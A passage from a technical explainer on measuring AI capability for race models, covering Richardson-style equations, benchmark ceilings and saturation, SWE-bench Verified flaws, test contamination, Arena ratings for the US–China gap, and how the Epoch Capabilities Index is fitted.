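In the remaining runs the lead was widening, but after 20 years it averaged only about 30%. A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly affects whether the lead fades. Sytsma attributes 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps to runs with a positive λ₁, 80 to reinvestment in hardware and only 2 to the loop between technology and deployment.

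The four-in-five figure in the table largely reflects the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, and is not an estimate of the chance that a lead becomes permanent. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and every positive value makes the system unstable. Because λ₂ is always negative, a positive λ₁ makes λ₁λ₂ negative, so the stability condition λ₁λ₂ > βρ fails. The conditions for scarce hardware also fail, because λ₃ + μ is never positive within Sytsma's ranges. The choice of range therefore guaranteed that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would diverge. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and about 5% reached a hundredfold gap.

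The sign of λ₁ also affects how much the follower can do to prevent a large gap. Sytsma tested a package of controls on computing power and hardware supply, starting once the leader is five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevents a hundredfold gap in 6% of the runs with a positive λ₁ and in 68% of the others. Users of the model therefore need to know whether technology gaps reinforce themselves, and the answer depends on how they measure technology.

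For the two developers who stay 10 ECI points apart while each gains 15 points a year, the change in their gap Δx over two years depends on the choice of X. If X is the index score, Δx shrinks from 0.07 to 0.06. If X is the time horizon, Δx stays at 1.39. If productivity grows exponentially with the horizon, so that ln X is the number of hours, Δx rises from 3 to 192. From these figures alone, λ₁ would appear negative in the first case, zero in the second and positive in the third.

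Sytsma lists linearity among the model's limitations. The equations are a first-order approximation around a reference point, and their coefficients are constant, although in reality they might vary. For instance, copying might speed up when the gap is large, because the follower has more to gain from it. Sytsma adds that if catching up did become stronger as the gap grew, the gap would approach a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit.

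The logarithm makes this limitation more serious. With a positive λ₁, the logarithm of the ratio, Δx, grows exponentially, so the ratio grows faster than exponentially. At λ₁ = 0.1, Δx doubles about every seven years even without the effect of deployment. A twofold lead then becomes fourfold after 7 years, 16-fold after 14 and 256-fold after 21. The hundredfold gaps come from applying an approximation far from the point where it is most reliable. Sytsma found that lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 changes the share of such runs by only about one percentage point, but this tests the choice of threshold and not the equation.

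### Capability measured in units of safety

Other models treat the race as a contest that one side wins outright. The best known of these is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum M, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − E, where E is the enmity between teams.

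Because the model subtracts s from c, capability and safety share a unit. One unit of capability is the advantage a team gains by abandoning all precautions. If this advantage were worth 15 ECI points, teams spread over 15 points would have M = 1 and teams spread over 30 would have M = 2. Armstrong and his co-authors use no data to set M.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/M, and winning instead of a rival is worth sE. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε/n, since the team might have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

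s = M/(nE)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. For two teams with full enmity, E = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% if M = 1 and zero if M = 2.

More information about capability can increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 67% for M = 1 and 33% for M = 2. If every team knows every other team's capability as well, the risk stays at 67% for M = 1 but rises to 42% for M = 2. The leading team can then be only as cautious as its lead over the runner-up allows.

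Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar unit in a game between two states. Each either pauses its work on superintelligence or races with a 15% risk of losing control. If both make the same choice, the stronger state wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

This is the logistic curve, applied to the capability gap Δ and stretched by the technological uncertainty σ. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to one's capability. Only differences in capability matter, so an interval scale is enough, provided that the benefit of racing is measured in the same unit. The paper describes Δ as a combination of computing power, research progress and GDP, but gives no formula for combining them and no value for any real pair of countries.

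The size of Δ can change what the states do. Suppose that the winner takes everything, that σ = 0.1, and that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good. At Δ = 0, each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. At Δ = 0.2, the stronger state pauses whatever its rival does, and the weaker one races. A modeller who cannot tell a gap of 0 from one of 0.2 does not know which situation the states are in.

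Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes easier to sustain when the winner gains less over the loser, which they report agrees with *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024). This result does not require a measure of capability.

### Shares of tasks and levels of autonomy

Another option is to define capability by counting. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, define it as the share of all tasks that an AI can do for less than the human wage. They write this share as m and give country i a security payoff of

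mᵢ − ψmⱼ

where mⱼ is the rival's share and ψ is the weight that the country places on it. With shares of 0.5 and 0.4, the payoff is 0.1 if ψ = 1 and −0.1 if ψ = 1.5.

Adding a constant c to both capabilities changes the payoff by c(1 − ψ), so the capability measure needs a meaningful zero unless ψ = 1. The share m has one, since m = 0 means that AI can do no task more cheaply than people. It also has a ceiling of 1, so any gap between two countries closes once both reach it. Measuring m would require a list of every task in the economy, with a weight and an automation cost for each. Benchmarks cover a small, unrepresentative part of such a list and mostly record whether an AI succeeds, not what it costs compared with a worker.

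A search found no published model that puts measured AI scores into Richardson's equations. The closest is *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), which simulates a race in autonomous weapons between a dominant nation and a rising one. It expands a 1984 computer version of Richardson's equations about American and Soviet nuclear forces, drawing on the literature and interviews with Dutch defence researchers, army staff and entrepreneurs. Most of the runs lead to an arms race, and in most of those races the dominant nation loses its advantage.

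Many of the simulation's variables are easy to count, such as budgets and numbers of weapons. The simulation represents AI capability as the weapons' level of autonomy, on a scale devised by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. One of the simulated treaties sets a maximum of level 5, at which a system carries out its own suggestions once a human approves them.

These levels form only an ordinal scale, but the simulation treats autonomy as a property that new weapons carry into the stock, and tracking such a property normally involves averaging. A fleet with half its systems at level 2 and half at level 8 has the same average as a fleet entirely at level 5. If someone relabelled level 8 as level 20, the mixed fleet's average would rise to 11, even though the order of the levels would be unchanged. In the simulation, general progress in AI continues at the same pace whether or not the two nations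 are racing.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model the capabilities of cyberattackers and defenders as state variables that develop in response to each other, and name Richardson as the model's direct forerunner. In a simpler, static version, the attacker's capability multiplies the harm from catastrophic attacks. Once it passes a threshold (e²/3, or about 2.46, with the paper's example values), the defender does best to spend its whole budget on prevention rather than detection. Using capability as a multiplier requires a ratio scale, on which a score of 2 means twice the harm of a score of 1, and no test of hacking skill is guaranteed to have such a scale. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem.

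The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, ties its equations to measured time horizons, so its capability variable is expressed in hours of human work. But it was built to forecast when AI will take over AI research, so it does not supply coefficients for how one rival responds to another.

### When an unmeasured variable is enough

Theorists have a good reason to use variables that nobody has measured, because a model can be useful without precise values. Armstrong and his co-authors mention several ways to make their model more realistic but argue that the simple version is enough for useful insights. Nagaraj and Lee see the structure of their model as its contribution. Sytsma goes furthest, defining a decisive advantage by whether feedback widens the gap between competitors, which makes it possible to study that advantage without knowing exactly what AGI will be able to do. Wide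 ranges for the coefficients then replace precise estimates.

The defence works best for claims that something is possible. Sytsma counters the common assumption that only self-improving AI could give one country permanent economic dominance with an example in which all three gaps tend to close at 20% a year, but strong feedback between deployment and technology (β = ρ = 0.9) still drives the blocs apart. One coherent example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and would be no more convincing if X had a unit. Roussel and colleagues likewise need only one plausible set of payoffs to show that a pause can be in a state's own interest.

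Even the direction of an effect can depend on how capability is measured. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more enmity never reduces the risk, and more teams never reduce it when no team knows anyone's capability. Both results hold for every value of M, but the one about the number of teams relies on capability being spread evenly between 0 and M.

Suppose instead that capability follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that weak teams are common and strong ones rare. Lowering safety by ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/(nm), because the strongest teams tend to be further apart when there are more of them. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

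s = m/E

and n has dropped out. Extra teams no longer add any danger, while enmity still does. The evenness of the spread depends on the scale, since a monotone transformation can turn an even distribution into an exponential one. So a qualitative result is safe without measurement only if it holds for every shape that the capability scale might reasonably have, as well as for every value of the coefficients.

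Unmeasured variables are least useful for deciding what to do in a particular race. If teams know only their own capability and enmity is 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 72% when M = 1. When M = 5, the same increase lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and they are less likely to win against more rivals. A regulator who wants to know whether merging AI developers would make the race safer has to find out how far apart they are in capability, relative to what they could gain by neglecting safety.

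## Using a single benchmark score, and how it misleads

The easiest way to measure the gap between two AI developers is to compare their scores on one benchmark. The scores are public, so a modeller can put them directly into a race equation as x and y. But percentage scores are limited to between 0 and 100, and ability may have no such limits, so a race model fitted to scores can be wrong even if every score is accurate.

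### Floors and ceilings

A model that knows nothing can still score well above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone gives 25%. If a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = c + (1 − c)p

where c is the chance of guessing right. With c = 0.25, a score of 40% means that the model knows 20% of the answers, and a score of 55% means that it knows 40%. The second model knows twice as much, but its score is only 1.4 times as high. Tests without guessing have a floor too. If every task is too hard, a poor model and a fairly good one both score close to zero.

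A test also has a ceiling, where it saturates because all its tasks are too easy. Faulty questions lower the ceiling. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the key's errors.

The number of faulty questions in a benchmark is hard to know. After a second review of a random sample from FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some corrections may not have changed which answers counted as right, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored above 58% on the old version.

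Published error rates need checking as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. But its chart labels this figure "Precision@50", which normally means that 42% of the 50 most suspicious questions turned out to be invalid, or 21 questions in a test of more than 1,300.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by its expected random error to get a ratio R, and then compute

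saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. It was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.

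The figure of 29 depends on how one estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few huge tests don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. The index is 0.96 if the test is treated as having 20 questions, but 0.44 if all 400 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full counts on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index can also be high when the top models all do badly. They call this stagnation, because better models may spread out again later.

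### What one percentage point is worth

Between the floor and the ceiling, how much ability a point represents depends on how many tasks are close to the model's level. Suppose a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic curve. The benchmark score is the average of these probabilities. A rise in ability mainly helps with tasks that the model solves about half the time, since it already solves the much easier ones and still fails the much harder ones. The table shows how many percentage points one unit of ability adds on three imaginary tests.

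| Rise in ability | All tasks at difficulty 0 | Difficulties spread evenly from −5 to 5 | Half the tasks at −3, half at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 0 to 1 | 23 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

A developer that improves at a constant pace seems to speed up and then slow down on the first test, progress steadily on the second, and stall halfway on the third.

A FrontierMath score doesn't show which problems a model solved. The benchmark has 295 problems in its three main tiers and 43 exceptionally hard ones in a fourth. A model that solves half of them isn't halfway to automating mathematics. If its score on the main tiers rises by 20 points, it has solved about 59 more problems. Its mathematical ability may have improved across the board, or it may have learned one technique that solves dozens of similar problems. The rate of change that goes into a race equation is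 the same either way. To find out which happened, one has to look at the individual problems, and the score then adds little.

The choice of problems can decide which model is ahead. Suppose one model solves 40% of the main tiers and 20% of the fourth tier, while another solves 60% and 5%. If every problem counts equally, the second model leads 53% to 37%. If the fourth tier makes up two-thirds of the score, the first leads 27% to 23%.

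Real benchmarks change in this way when their makers update them. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 point apart on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but Stanford HAI puts the gap at 9 points on MMLU-Pro, the test's harder successor. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports a larger shift on a benchmark that grades whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI's changes. Claude Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by 54.6% to 50.0% on version 1.1, and by 45.5% to 23.9% on version 2.0, which has bigger tasks and stricter grading. A term proportional to the gap would be nearly five times as large on the new version, although the models are the same. SWE-2 also fell from third to last among the six models compared, so the new version did more than stretch the old scale.

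### How a ceiling distorts a fitted race model

Suppose two rivals with abilities θ of 2 and 1 take a test whose score is σ(θ), so they score 88% and 73%. Both then gain one unit of ability a year.

| Years elapsed | Leader | Follower | Score gap, points | Ability gap, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 | 1 |

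The leader's score rises by 7.2 points in the first year, 2.9 in the second and 1.1 in the third. Plotted against its score at the start of each year, these gains lie almost on a straight line with a slope of −0.6. In Richardson's equation, this slope is −a, where a is the drag coefficient. The fit therefore makes the developer appear to hold back more as it gets stronger, perhaps because of cost, even though its ability is rising as fast as ever.

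A little calculus shows where the false restraint comes from. If ability rises at a constant rate r, the score changes at the rate

ds/dt = r·s(1 − s)

Near the ceiling, the factor s is almost 1, so this becomes

ds/dt ≈ r − rs

which is Richardson's equation with g = r, a = r and k = 0. The faster the real progress, the more restraint the model finds. With yearly data the slope is close to −(1 − e^(−r)) instead of −r, because the drag also acts within each year. If both rivals gained two units of ability a year instead of one, the slope would steepen from −0.6 to about −0.85.

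Adding the follower's score to the regression doesn't help. Close to the ceiling, the follower's distance from 100% is always about e, or 2.7, times the leader's, so the two scores carry the same information. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of the leader's own level on its slowdown from the effect of its rival's. It could just as well produce a negative k, as if the leader reduced its effort whenever the follower improved.

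The score gap also misleads by making the follower seem to catch up. By Sytsma's measure, the logarithm of the ratio, the gap falls from 0.19 to 0.01 in three years, a rate of about −0.93 a year. The strongest tendency to catch up in Sytsma's range for λ₁ is −0.30. A modeller who used the scores would conclude that the lead is disappearing by itself about three times as fast, and might advise a government that it has no lead left to protect or to give up for the sake of caution.

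Both errors reverse when s is close to 0. The factor 1 − s is then almost 1, so the equation becomes ds/dt ≈ rs and the score grows exponentially. Gaps between scores also widen. The same steady progress can therefore look like a runaway race on a new, hard benchmark and like restraint on an old one.

### Has the gap between the United States and China closed?

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Fortune (2026) reported that China had nearly closed it. The evidence comes from Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings like those in chess. Under the usual chess formula, a model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their direct comparisons.

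| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Expected share of wins for the US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 85% |
| February 2025 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 56% |

These ratings have no fixed maximum, and the gap has fallen far too much since 2023 for the change to be an accident. But between February 2025 and March 2026 it grew from 5 points to 39. The same report describes the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as having "reopened". That gap was 49 points, which corresponds to 57% of wins, hardly different from the 56% for a 39-point gap.

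Stanford HAI also expresses the American lead as 2.7%, which is 39 points divided by a rating of 1,464. The ratings have an arbitrary zero, as ECI scores do, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the percentage to 1.6% without changing the 39-point gap.

Arena can also have a less visible ceiling. If both models answer an easy question well, voters see little difference and the votes split evenly. Suppose the American model would win 85% of the votes on hard questions, as in 2023, but only one question in six is hard. It then wins about 56% overall, a lead of roughly 41 points. So the lead of March 2026 could mean that the models are nearly equal, or that they still differ greatly on hard questions.

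A lag in time is more informative here because it doesn't depend on how the scale is spaced. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The comparison uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Some of its scores come from only a few tests, and China may have better closed models. Still, half a year is a substantial lag, so the claim that the gap has closed seems too strong. The ratings do support the weaker claim that voters now find the two countries' best models much closer than they did in 2023.

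### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is the best-documented example of a single score failing. In each task, an AI has to fix a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had screened a larger collection for bad tasks, and it became a standard measure of progress. In the six months to February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

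OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the models or the test had reached a limit. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that the fix didn't need. One task required a function named "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
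- In 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task description. One description explained a single bug, while the tests checked the fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the slowdown would look very different. On a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, the step from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 units of ability. On a curve that levels off at about 84%, the same step is a gain of 1.25 units, more than three times as much.

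But models do pass some of the faulty tasks, probably because of contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

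OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorized details of every task. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to draw out those details, while another model judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. When given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash output the wording of the problem and the lines of code that fixed it.

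The record has since reached 93.9%, about 52 tasks more than an 84% ceiling would allow. Contamination can explain this, but a good programmer can also guess some unstated requirements from a project's conventions, and the reviewers may have been too strict. We can't tell from the score alone how much each factor contributed.

The tests can pass poor fixes as well as reject correct ones. METR (2026) had project maintainers review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic grading, and found that the maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

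OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, on which the same interrogation had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks systematically. In early October, Stewart (2026) announced the launch of its Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported eight more results. Epoch AI graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge the other four. It also labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed", although it had earlier estimated that benchmark's error rate at only 5 to 10%.

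In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audits, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful to modellers, who could fit the race equations to each score and see whether the coefficients change. Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

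### How much contamination and tuning add to a score

OpenAI's questioning of models proves that they have seen test material, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved allow a rough estimate. If it solved all of them from memory, contamination added 6.2 points on those tasks alone, as much as the record score had risen in the preceding six months. The true effect could be larger, because memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks, or smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 without it.

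Another way to detect prior knowledge is to compare an old test with a new one of the same kind. Epoch AI has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't prove that Astra can do without old knowledge. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning are about 3.4 times as good in the sequel, while Astra's are 2.6 times as good. Astra's smaller improvement might reflect missing knowledge of the new game, but the difference is small and the human figures are only estimates. These numbers fit Mantell and Stewart's conclusion that the models' success in the original did not come solely from prior knowledge.

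Developers can also tune a model to a test without training it on the questions. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to improve its position on leaderboards, which Meta disputed. Stanford HAI describes research from the same year that found two ways to gain an advantage on Arena. A company can test several variants privately and publish only the best, or train on Arena-style data, which improves results on tests derived from Arena.

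Choosing the highest-rated variant of a model inflates its rating even if all the variants are equally good. If random error in the ratings has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-rated of ten identical variants will be rated 7.7 points too high on average. The leading models of the top four companies were only 22 points apart in March 2026.

A difference of a few points can come from how people ran the test, so a modeller has to rule that out before blaming contamination or tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold, the software through which a model uses its tools, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder reports that even on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, one model's score varied between 74% and 80% depending on the settings. Scores also rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified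 setup in February 2026, so a modeller who combined the old and new results would overestimate how fast models improved.

Epoch AI can catch some of these differences by comparing the GPQA Diamond scores that developers report with the results of its own standardised runs. This can expose a favourable setup or selective reporting, but not contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score well whoever runs the test.

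### Why unequal contamination is worse

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the tasks and solves the rest at rate s, the score it would get without memorisation. Its score is then m + (1 − m)s. The table applies this formula to a leader that would score 70% without memorisation and a follower that would score 60%.

| Tasks memorised | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
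| None | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 10% by both | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| 10% by the follower only | 70% | 64% | 6 |
| 25% by both | 77.5% | 70% | 7.5 |
| 25% by the follower only | 70% | 70% | 0 |

When both rivals' scores are equally inflated, the zero of their shared scale moves and its unit shrinks. The leader stays ahead, and if m is constant over time, the inflation also doesn't affect whether the race is stable. When only the follower's score is inflated, the two scores are no longer on the same scale, so every comparison between them is unreliable, including which rival leads.

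Contamination can also distort the estimated lag. If ability rises by one unit a year on the logistic curve, uncontaminated scores of 70% and 60% put the follower 5.3 months behind. If only the follower has 10% contamination, the lag appears to be 3.3 months. If both have 10%, the estimate is still 5.3 months, provided that the leader's earlier models had memorised the same share of the benchmark. If the leader's contamination is recent, the follower's inflated score matches an older, uncontaminated score of the leader's, and the lag again appears to be 3.3 months.

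A race model fitted to benchmark scores can overstate how strongly the follower reacts to the leader. If the follower starts training on test material soon after the leader releases a strong model, the follower's score jumps, and the regression attributes the jump to the leader's level. The coefficient l, which measures the follower's reaction to the leader, is then large even though only the follower's training data has changed.

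Developers don't have equal access to test material. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That doesn't show that OpenAI has trained on the problems, but no rival has had the same opportunity to do so, so comparisons between OpenAI and other developers are more reliable on problems that OpenAI hasn't seen.

### When a raw score is good enough

A modeller can still use a raw score as x in a race equation if the model uses one benchmark, stays in the middle of its range and covers only a short period. On the logistic curve, a small gain in ability adds points in proportion to s(1 − s). This product stays between 0.21 and 0.25 as the score goes from 30 to 70%, so equal steps in the score are nearly equal steps in ability. From 85 to 95% it falls from 0.13 to 0.05. But the middle of the range is safe only if the tasks have a reasonable spread of difficulty. On the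 imaginary test with half its tasks very easy and half very hard, the score moves least in the middle.

Both rivals also need to take the same version of the test with comparable scaffolds, and the gap between their scores has to be larger than chance would produce. If two models each score around 50%, random error alone can create a gap of 6 points on a test of 500 tasks and 21 points on the 43 problems of FrontierMath's fourth tier. These figures are for independent results, and the error is usually somewhat smaller when both models attempt the same tasks.

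The most restrictive condition is that a single benchmark is useful only for a short period. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. At that pace, a score rises from 30% to 70% in 16 months, which is long enough to compare two developers but may not give a modeller many more data points than the four that Richardson had. A longer series requires either combining several benchmarks into one scale or using a measure such as METR's time horizon, whose set of tasks also has a ceiling.

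## Building one scale from many benchmarks

Benchmarks can be combined into one longer scale because some models are tested on both a new benchmark and an older one, and their scores show how much harder the new one is. Anson Ho and colleagues used these overlaps in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to place models from several years on one scale. Epoch AI keeps a version of that scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

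### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark slope, α, determines how fast the score rises around that point. Every model has one C and every benchmark has one D and one α. Nobody observes these numbers directly, so they all have to come from the scores.

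Ho and colleagues start from a simpler model, in which a score rises in a straight line with capability between 0 and 100%. The logistic curve instead levels off gradually near those limits. It is steeper for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard tasks.

The equation comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In its usual form, each question has its own difficulty, and the data are individual right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question with partial credit, because individual answers are unavailable for many benchmarks. This lets them use far more benchmarks, but it makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding any information.

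### An example with three models

Solving the equation for the part in brackets gives

ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D)

where s is the score. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Suppose that three models, P, Q and R, take an easy test and a hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Log-odds | Hard test | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 0.0 | 12% | −2.0 |
| Q | 88% | 2.0 | 27% | −1.0 |
| R | 99% | 4.6 | 62% | 0.5 |

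1. Choose a scale by giving the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale a model's capability equals its log-odds on the easy test, so P is at 0 and Q is at 2.
2. Find the hard test's slope. Q is 2 units above P, but its log-odds on the hard test are only 1 higher, so α = 0.5.
3. Find the hard test's difficulty. For Q, −1 = 0.5(2 − D), so D = 4.
4. Place R using the hard test. Since 0.5 = 0.5(C − 4), R is at 5.

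The capability gaps are therefore 2 units between P and Q and 3 units between Q and R. On the easy test alone, the first gap looks larger, because Q beats P by 38 points and R beats Q by only 11. R has almost saturated that test. A score of 98% instead of 99% would lower R's log-odds there from 4.6 to 3.9, and a perfect score would make them infinite. On the hard test, a one-point change in score changes R's log-odds by less than 0.1.

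A fourth model, S, took only the easy test and scored 73%. Its log-odds are 1.0, so it is 4 units below R. This comparison would work even if R had never taken the easy test, because step 4 uses only R's score on the hard one. The scores of P and Q link the two tests, so S and R can be compared.

One shared model would not have been enough. With Q alone, a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 4 would fit the hard test as well as a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3, and R's lead over Q would be 3 units in one case and 1.5 in the other. Two shared models of different ability determine both the slope and the difficulty, and any further ones provide a check. Here, a capability of 5 predicts a score of 99.3% for R on the easy test, close to its actual 99%.

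### Fitting the real data

Ho and colleagues applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, after removing models with three or fewer scores because they do little to connect the benchmarks. The remaining 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, and the other scores came from outside sources, which often tested different models in different ways.

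The model has a capability for each AI model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Two of these values have to be fixed by hand, which leaves 253 to estimate. No set of values reproduces every score exactly, so the fit minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. The fitted values explain 86% of the variation in scores, with a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical prediction is about 10 percentage points off.

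Individual errors can be much larger. In data that Epoch AI published around the launch of the ECI, the small Chinese model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and the much bigger Falcon-40B both had index values of about 104, so a race equation that uses the index would have nearly the same value for both. But on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen scored 66% and Falcon 25%. Qwen's training data may have included more mathematics, or the test itself.

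The results are fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, the leading models' yearly gain mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale also made little difference. However, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits about as well as the logistic curve, so the logistic curve's good fit doesn't show that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability.

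### Why the zero and unit are a choice

In the example, step 1 arbitrarily set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10, adding 100 to each and dividing the slopes by 10 would leave every predicted score unchanged. P, Q and R would then be at 100, 120 and 150, and the tests would have difficulties of 100 and 140 and slopes of 0.1 and 0.05. Because both versions predict the same scores, no amount of test data can be used to choose between them.

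Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a capability of 0 means only that a model is level with that benchmark. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The two models are about 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit on the original scale is roughly 24 ECI points.

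### How Epoch AI computes the index now

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the equation. Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, write that Epoch AI made the change because the new model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

A Bayesian fit produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, called draws, instead of a single best set. Sets that fit the scores better appear more often. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the standard run makes four series of 1,000 draws. A model's ECI is its average across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power.

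The fit also has to assume how much a score can differ from its expected value μ by chance. Each benchmark b has its own noise level σ_b, and the standard deviation of its scores is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

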